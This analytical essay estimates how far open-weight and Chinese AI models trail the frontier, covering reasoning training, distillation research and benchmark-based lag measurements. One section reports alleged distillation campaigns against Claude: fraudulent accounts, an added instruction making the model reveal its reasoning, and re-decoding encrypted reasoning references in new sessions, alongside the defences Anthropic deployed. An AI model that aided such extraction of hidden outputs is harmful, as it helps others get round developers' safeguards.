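### Reasoning training at DeepSeek and OpenAI

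DeepSeek and OpenAI both added reasoning training to general-purpose models at around the same time, which makes a rough natural experiment. Epoch AI's ECI scores allow three ways of pairing the models:

| Comparison | Developer | Model without reasoning training | Reasoning model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reasoning models | DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, January 2025: 139.9 | 6.7 |
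| | OpenAI | GPT-4o, November 2024: 129.4 | o1, December 2024: 142.8 | 13.5 |
| Later reasoning models | DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, May 2025: 142.2 | 9.1 |
| | OpenAI | GPT-4o, November 2024: 129.4 | o3, April 2025: 147.3 | 17.9 |
| Later models of both kinds | DeepSeek | V3, March 2025: 137.2 | R1, May 2025: 142.2 | 5.0 |
| | OpenAI | GPT-4.1, April 2025: 137.6 | o3, April 2025: 147.3 | 9.7 |

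OpenAI's gain is about twice DeepSeek's in all three comparisons. In the first two, OpenAI started from the weaker model, as GPT-4o scored lower than V3. In the third, the starting models were almost level. Something other than the starting score must therefore explain most of the difference in gains.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did more reasoning training or did it better. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, while Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's May 2025 model used only about 20% more total training compute than V3.

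The comparison has several other problems. OpenAI has not disclosed which base model o3 uses. The gain is 17.9 points if it was GPT-4o, but if it was something closer to GPT-4.1, much of that gain came from a better base. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on the outputs of one of its own reasoning models, which raised V3's starting score and makes the later gain look smaller. Each score also has an uncertainty range about 8 to 10 points wide, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of compute at 130 as at 145.

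Scores for OpenAI's smaller models do not show that weaker models gain less from enhancements. In April 2025, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1.7 points below GPT-4.1, while the small reasoning model o4-mini scored only 0.4 points below o3. In September 2024, o1-mini scored slightly higher than o1-preview, the larger model released on the same day. These differences are well within the margin of error, and OpenAI may have trained the small models on the outputs of larger ones.

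### Who gains from which enhancement

In 2022 and 2023, larger models gained more than smaller ones from step-by-step prompting and basic tool use. Serious trailing developers have since built models capable enough to benefit from these techniques, so there is little reason to expect prompting to widen the gap between them and the frontier.

Across the model sizes researchers have tested, reinforcement learning raises the scores of stronger base models by more points, and the gain is probably also larger in compute-equivalent terms. This advantage shrinks above about 32 billion parameters, and relevant pre-training data can matter more than size. When two developers both have very large models, differences in spending, data and method are likely to matter more than a modest difference between their base models. The comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI is consistent with this but too confounded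 to establish it.

A weaker model can make up for lower ability by making many attempts when a reliable checker can pick out the correct ones, as in programming and some mathematics. Voting without a checker adds more to models that are already usually right. Scaffolds could add more to either weak or strong models. Finding out which would take an experiment that runs the same scaffolds on weak and strong models from one family and expresses the gains as equivalent amounts of compute.

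## Whether learning from a stronger model's outputs changes the balance

Leaders and followers can both use reinforcement learning and scaffolds, though one side may gain more from them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, favours followers more clearly. A trailing developer can train on the outputs of the frontier developer's model, but the developer with the best model has no stronger model to learn from.

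### How distillation works

A developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. It saves the answers, preferably with the teacher's written-out reasoning, and discards any that are wrong or unsuitable. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the saved text one token at a time, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

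Training on a stronger model's outputs is often called distillation, but this is a looser use of the word than the original, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In the original 2015 method, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the finished text.

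The teacher's reasoning can be worth much more than its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the reasoning of three commercial models and tested it on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH):

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
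| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The untrained student model scored so low that it may have failed partly because it didn't present its answers in the expected form, so the second row is a better baseline. Compared with that row, training on the reasoning added about 50 points on the school problems but only 1 to 5 on the harder ones. Training on summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than training on the full text.

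### Why followers benefit more

Leaders use distillation too, mostly to make cheaper models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as routine at frontier laboratories. The resulting models can be good. Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. A leader can also use a large unreleased model to improve the one it sells. Lambert thinks this largely explains why Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus. But the leader has to pay for the large model first, whereas a follower pays only for access.

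Leading developers often train their models on the work of human experts instead of a stronger model's outputs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes how Western laboratories pay data companies billions of dollars for experts in fields such as medicine and finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, suspects that Chinese laboratories could hire such experts at home but prefer to copy models because it is far cheaper.

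If distillation triples the follower's effective compute and leaves the leader's unchanged, the ratio of effective compute in the earlier example falls from 10 to 3.3, and the lag falls from 12 months to about six. The lag stays at about six months as long as the follower keeps getting the same benefit.

### Orca and the models distilled from R1

An early example is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft fine-tuned in 2023 on detailed explanations written by larger models. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this produced a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on a range of benchmarks. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% as much compute as the model's original training, which is high compared with other enhancements in their survey but small relative to a tenfold gain.

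DeepSeek did something similar with reasoning in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. After finishing R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller existing models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these students outperformed the versions that their original developers had trained to follow instructions. Epoch AI compares the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with R1 itself:

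| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached about 90% of R1's score on AIME, and the smallest only 36%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Because these estimates differ so widely, neither is a good measure of the gain in general ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad set of abilities.

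### What students fail to learn

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) looked more closely at what small students learn from a teacher. It used a different method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and the teacher rates each token by the probability the teacher would have given it. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the tokens the teacher rated highly. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation.

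| Student | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Many attempts, before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *With long reasoning (teacher: 86%)* | | | |
| 4 billion parameters | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| 1.7 billion | 36% | 39% | 66% |
| 0.6 billion | 24% | 29% | 59% |
| *Without long reasoning (teacher: 60%)* | | | |
| 4 billion parameters | 43% | 55% | 74% |
| 1.7 billion | 29% | 44% | 65% |
| 0.6 billion | 5% | 33% | 51% |

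After distillation, no student model solved more problems in one attempt than it could solve in many attempts before. The students mostly became more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes, and at most an eighth of the improvement came from problems they had never solved.

The small student models also failed to learn when to stop reasoning. The teacher's signal favored stopping where a student had stopped at a right answer, but gave almost no push to stop anywhere in a solution that ran on. Distillation therefore kept the stops at right answers and removed the others. Before distillation, about half of the 4-billion-parameter model's stops were at a right answer, compared with 4% of the smallest model's, so the smallest model was left with almost no stops. It often wrote down the correct value and then continued until it ran out of space.

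These limits may be weaker for ordinary distillation, where the student trains on complete solutions that it might never have produced. The models were also tiny compared with those of serious trailing developers. But the results fit the pattern among models distilled from R1, where smaller models kept less of the teacher's ability.

A stronger teacher doesn't always make a stronger student. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a scaffold that called a small model between 3 and 85 times in a branching tree. More calls almost always improved the teacher, but the student showed no clear trend. A 1.7-billion-parameter student still trailed the teacher after more training and better data, while a 4-billion-parameter student surpassed it. Lambert reports a similar problem at larger scale in *How distillation is used today and what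 performance uplift it gives*. The leading open projects have had great trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model is often the best teacher.

A student model can surpass its teacher if it has more capacity or other training. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which tested distillation during pre-training, one student outscored its weaker teacher on most benchmarks. A trailing developer can therefore exceed the model it learns from, but doing so takes something that the teacher's outputs don't supply.

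### What American companies and officials allege

The first big dispute followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around restrictions to take the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. More accusations followed in 2026, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* lists statements by OpenAI on 12 February, Anthropic on 23 February and the White House on 23 April. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000.

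Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, alleges much larger campaigns:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

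According to Anthropic, the developers mostly accessed Claude through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. It alleges that Alibaba added to each request an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from resellers. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific laboratories with high confidence, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its account records.

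American agencies went further the same month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of distillation and call it the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort but not of how much the models improved. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both. DeepSeek could have used it only for a later update.

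The evidence on Kimi K3 is contested too. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak scores at exploiting software flaws support the allegation, since Anthropic's filters would have kept such material out of the data. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models, and the only attempt it describes to collect Fable's outputs is Zhipu's. Moonshot could still have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller.

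The accused developers have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University argues that the United States is using the issue to unite its legislators and agencies behind a common agenda. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects to treating the behaviour of three laboratories as that of the whole country, though Anthropic and the agencies had together named eight by September.

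### How leaders try to prevent it

Leaders' main defence is to hide their models' reasoning. Claude returns a summary, plus an encrypted reference that lets a later request pick up the original reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by pasting the reference into a new session and having Claude turn it back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the part of a conversation before the reasoning, a common step in such attacks. It also uses classifiers to look for extraction attempts, bans accounts and can require users to prove their identity. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful.

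In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut harvested data by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the estimate as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, and Martindale points out that conversations bought from third parties are much harder to stop.

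Even a large cut in the number of exchanges may leave a developer with enough to train on. One per cent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. Many of those exchanges would be unusable, but developers need good examples more than huge numbers of them.

### How much of open models' progress does distillation explain?

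Nobody has measured well how much learning from a stronger model's outputs changes the balance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the September disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Its contribution is hard to measure partly because developers use other models at many stages. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of using a GPT model to train a small data-processing model, which then prepares large amounts of data for something else. It is hard to say how much of the final result came from GPT.

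The best available estimate is Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The guess relies on the models distilled from R1 and on two indirect comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's saving in tokens. OpenAI's mini models do only slightly worse than their teachers on many tests, with perhaps several times fewer parameters. Epoch AI acknowledges that it's unclear how savings in tokens and parameters convert to savings in compute.

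Lambert is more sceptical. In February, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in a similar Olmo 3 dataset. Lambert thought this was enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but didn't consider it crucial or expect it to change their time lag measurably. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That judgement may not hold for DeepSeek's newer models, because it made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July if Anthropic's later count is right.

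Beren and Lambert both argue that distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. Copied reasoning gives a model a good starting point, but during reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own attempts. A developer without a stronger model to copy could produce a starting point by having its own model attempt each problem many times and fine-tuning it on the successes. Beren cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without copied examples, and concludes that losing access to American models wouldn't severely hamper Chinese laboratories. Beren thinks the real bottlenecks are engineering problems, such as building varied training tasks that models can't cheat on.

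Yet Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers used Claude for some of that engineering as well. Alibaba allegedly used it to help build reinforcement learning environments, Zhipu to judge model outputs and write tasks, and Xiaomi to produce reinforcement learning data in March and April. If so, the few million dollars that Xiaomi reported for its later reinforcement learning runs may leave out part of what made them work. Lambert replies that such uses involved very few samples and that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders at scale. Much of this use is also closer to hiring a skilled engineer than to distillation, and leading developers can get the same help from their own models at cost.

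Anthropic's new defences could provide a better test. If they work as well as Anthropic reports, and Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude, their models trained from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind. A stable lag would support Beren's view, but not conclusively, because the developers still have the data they collected earlier and can now train on the outputs of strong open-weight models. Lambert thinks the availability of these models weakens the case that open developers need Claude or GPT at all.

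### Why distillation alone can't remove the lag

A follower can't copy a model before getting access to it. Suppose a leader keeps a new model private for three months, and a follower then needs one month to collect outputs and three to train on them. The follower is seven months behind on anything it could learn only from that model, and collecting more data doesn't shorten the delay. The leader can lengthen the delay by restricting access to its best models. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But restrictions reduce sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop selling access to its models.

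To catch up completely, a follower has to add something of its own, such as better data or more reinforcement learning. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs as only the start of the long process of getting a model to perform like Kimi K3. Distillation can make that process cheaper and save a follower from repeating some of the leader's experiments. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, distillation could take months off a year-long lag, but a follower with a tenth of the compute would still be behind.

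## What measured lags between open and closed models show

In 2026, estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones ranged from about two months to about ten. Estimates for a single model varied almost as much. At its release in April, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on one widely used index and eight months behind on the US government's tests. Most of the variation comes from the choice of tests and the rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

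### How Epoch AI estimates the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, choosing the values that best reproduce the results. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

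When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The ECI applies this idea to whole benchmarks, so Epoch AI can compare models that haven't been run on the same set of tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

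The simplest way to turn scores into a lag is to find when a closed model first scored higher than the open one. The following lags apply this rule to Epoch AI's scores, and each is a minimum because another closed model may have reached the score sooner.

| Open-weight model | ECI | Closed model already above it | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.9 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
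| DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

Small differences in score can change these lags a lot. The May 2025 update of R1 scored 0.6 points below o1. One more point, far less than the uncertainty in each score, would have put it above o1 and cut its lag from five months to two, because the next frontier model above it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only two months old.

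Epoch AI's headline figure allows for this uncertainty by using the resampling rule described earlier, which counts an open model as having caught up with a frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch AI compares the two models' scores within each recalculation because a sample that raises one score often raises the other.

This rule favors open models, because a closed model can score higher in 95% of the recalculations and still count as matched. It also tends to shorten the lag of models with few test results, since their scores vary more from one recalculation to the next. The average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months under this rule, compared with six months if the open model must have the higher central estimate.

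The score gap supports six months as the better estimate of the typical lag. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and the frontier takes about seven months to rise that much at 14 points a year. The four-month figure is how far back one has to go to find a frontier model that was not clearly better than the open one.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one covers only five months. The scale has also shifted since Epoch AI compared the 7-point gap to the one between o3 and GPT-5, which were about 6 points apart in its October scores but less than 3 points apart in the May 2026 scores.

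### Why an older study found a lag of a year

In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka puts the same model much closer to the frontier in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculating that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out. He measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well as the open one. OpenAI released GPT-4o exactly 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

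Both figures can be right, because the frontier moved slowly between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An open model that took 16 months to pass GPT-4 also passed nearly everything released since. Counting forward from the closed model's release gives the time an advance stayed exclusive, while counting back from the open model's release gives the age of the equivalent closed frontier model. The second number can be far smaller when the frontier has moved slowly. Much of the apparent fall in the lag from a year in 2024 to three months in 2025 may come from such differences in method.

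### Public and private tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, or build training tasks that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks make this harder, and open models lag further behind closed ones on them. Across 17 benchmarks examined in mid-2026, open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

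Those figures come from about 110 measurements. For most of the benchmarks, the lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold, such as 50% or 55%, and an open model doing the same. Several things could make the measured lag on private tests too long. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model has more chances to cross a threshold early through luck. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower scores. OpenAI had access to some of the material in one private mathematics benchmark, and developers of closed models may have seen questions from another when the tests were run on their servers.

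Private tests also differ from public ones in what they measure. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so open models may be weaker at that kind of reasoning whether or not anyone has seen the questions. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar lag on a less common kind of test, with open models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs.

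In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert doubts that test-focused training fully explains open models' benchmark scores. Lambert presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, and notes that open models are very far behind on a few unusual tests. But they do unexpectedly well on many others, and Lambert considers them genuinely strong.

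### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluates AI models for the US government. In a report published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results made it look about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Some of CAISI's scores show where the difference arose:

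| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

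V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the two secret ones. It also did badly on a public set of hacking puzzles, so the secrecy of the tests can't fully explain where it fell behind.

CAISI combined the results using the same kind of formula as above, fitted to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high as V4 Pro's. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks for which CAISI reported V4 Pro's scores, so it alone may have carried about a fifth of the weight.

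Some readers distrusted CAISI. In the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought DeepSeek might have tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but also offered the less charitable reading that the US government had found American models ahead on tests that only it could run. An evaluator could also bias the results unintentionally by looking harder for technical faults when one country's models do badly. Such doubts are understandable because CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems, and when it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates".

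Most of these objections have good answers. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. Only CAISI can run PortBench, but ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an outside foundation. Private tests by people outside government also give a lag of eight months or more. CAISI's figure is therefore credible for harder and less familiar tasks, though the figure depends on how much weight those tasks deserve.

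CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the open-weight model performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. That lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but a change in the tests probably explains part of the difference. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on all seven of the listed tests in software, science and mathematics, and CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results.

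American and Chinese developers both seem to report inflated scores for their models. SPAR (2026), a research programme's comparison of American and Chinese models, found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones. The difference between the countries was not significant, which is some evidence that Chinese developers don't exaggerate more. The comparison can't detect training aimed at public tests, because that raises independently measured scores too. SPAR also found that the gap between the two countries' models varied nearly fivefold depending on the measure used.

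### Release-day lags and task lengths

Many of the shortest estimates use the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of the index to 324 open models and kept the 23 that had set a new record for open models. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The two-month figure for V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from this analysis.

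yaroslavvb's figures measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. A daily average, such as Epoch AI's, is therefore longer than the release-day lag by roughly half the time between record-setting models. There have been 23 records since 2023, or about one every two months, so averaging daily would add about a month to yaroslavvb's figures. That would bring them closer to Epoch AI's estimate but leave most of the disagreement with CAISI.

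Raschka's December figures show the same growth on a different scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as another estimate based on item response theory. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though still the best open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

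The difference in score was larger than the 93-day lag suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, a gap of 31 points. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score of 323 in June, so the frontier had risen by at most 45 points in nearly six months. The gap was therefore at least two thirds of that rise.

Another approach uses the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, fitted trends to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The closed frontier's time horizon was 1.74 times as long as the open frontier's and had been doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time the closed frontier needs to grow by that factor:

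5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. No other measure suggests such a dramatic change, which is a reason to be careful with the fit. Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction, and it has an interest in the result because it advocates for open software.

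### Models the leaders hold back

All of these estimates compare models that people outside the leading companies have been able to test. Epoch AI warns that leaders may hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which would make its estimate of the lag too short. It warns that the estimate may also be too short because open models perform worse on private tests.

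The size of this effect depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

Lag in development = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the delay between training and release at leading developers. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the delay before the public could use Fable 5 was 114 days, or almost four months. With that delay, and a follower that releases its model one month after training, a measured lag of four months means a development lag of nearly seven. GPT-4's delay would add six months to the measured lag instead of three, so hidden progress may have distorted older estimates more than recent ones.

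Holding back a model makes little difference to the measured lag if a rival soon releases something as good. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 90% on SWE-Bench Verified against GPT-5.5's 81%, but the two were almost level on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond. Counting Mythos Preview as a public model would therefore have moved the general frontier forward by only a few weeks on many tests.

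### The estimates side by side

| Date | Measure | Lag | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI's early study | about a year | Predates open reasoning models |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, average on the ECI since January 2023 | 3 months | Blends almost three years |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, 5% rule | 4 months | Counts near misses as catching up |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, strict rule | 6 months | Very small score differences can change it |
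| Mid-2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | Developers can train towards the tests |
| Mid-2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Tests more closed models than open ones |
| May 2026 | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | One abstract reasoning test may weigh heavily |
| July 2026 | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | Different tests from May |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, one combined index | 2–3.5 months | Measures only on release days |
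| September 2026 | Mozilla, task lengths | 4.4 months | Simplified fit |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 93 days | A single day on a single index |

Most of these estimates put the lag in general capability in 2026 at four to eight months. A figure near four months fits familiar tasks with public tests, and one near eight fits unfamiliar tasks. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, also give four to six months for Chinese open models, "depending how you measure", and eight to nine months for American ones before Ergo.

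The figures for open models don't apply directly to trailing developers as a group. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This lag is longer than its October estimate for open models, partly because Meta, an American company with a large budget, produced some of the best open models of 2023 and 2024.

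### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The longest series of measurements disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. On yaroslavvb's index, it has fallen steeply since the end of 2024. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown slowly since, on both public and private tests. The trends differ partly because they start from different models. The fall starts from DeepSeek-V3, which had the widest gap on yaroslavvb's index and came out on 26 December 2024, while the rise starts from DeepSeek-R1, which had the smallest gap on the 17 benchmarks and came out less than four weeks later.

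Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. That time roughly halved from each era to the next. In the first, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, they took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, the era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

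Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the researchers chose the models and tests for each era in hindsight. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on their third set of tests, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. The method also measures only how quickly open developers copy the first model of a new kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sped up, from releasing a model every 213 days on average in the first era to every 51 days in the third. By the time an open model matches the original breakthrough, they may have released several better ones.

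One extrapolation of a falling lag has already failed. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which reached zero on that date. Dborin, who founded a company that serves AI models, did not take the prediction seriously and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model three months behind on the Progress Index.

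Dborin's average combines very different results across subjects. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but grew moderately on most of the other tests. The headline index was misleading because much of the catching up had happened in coding.

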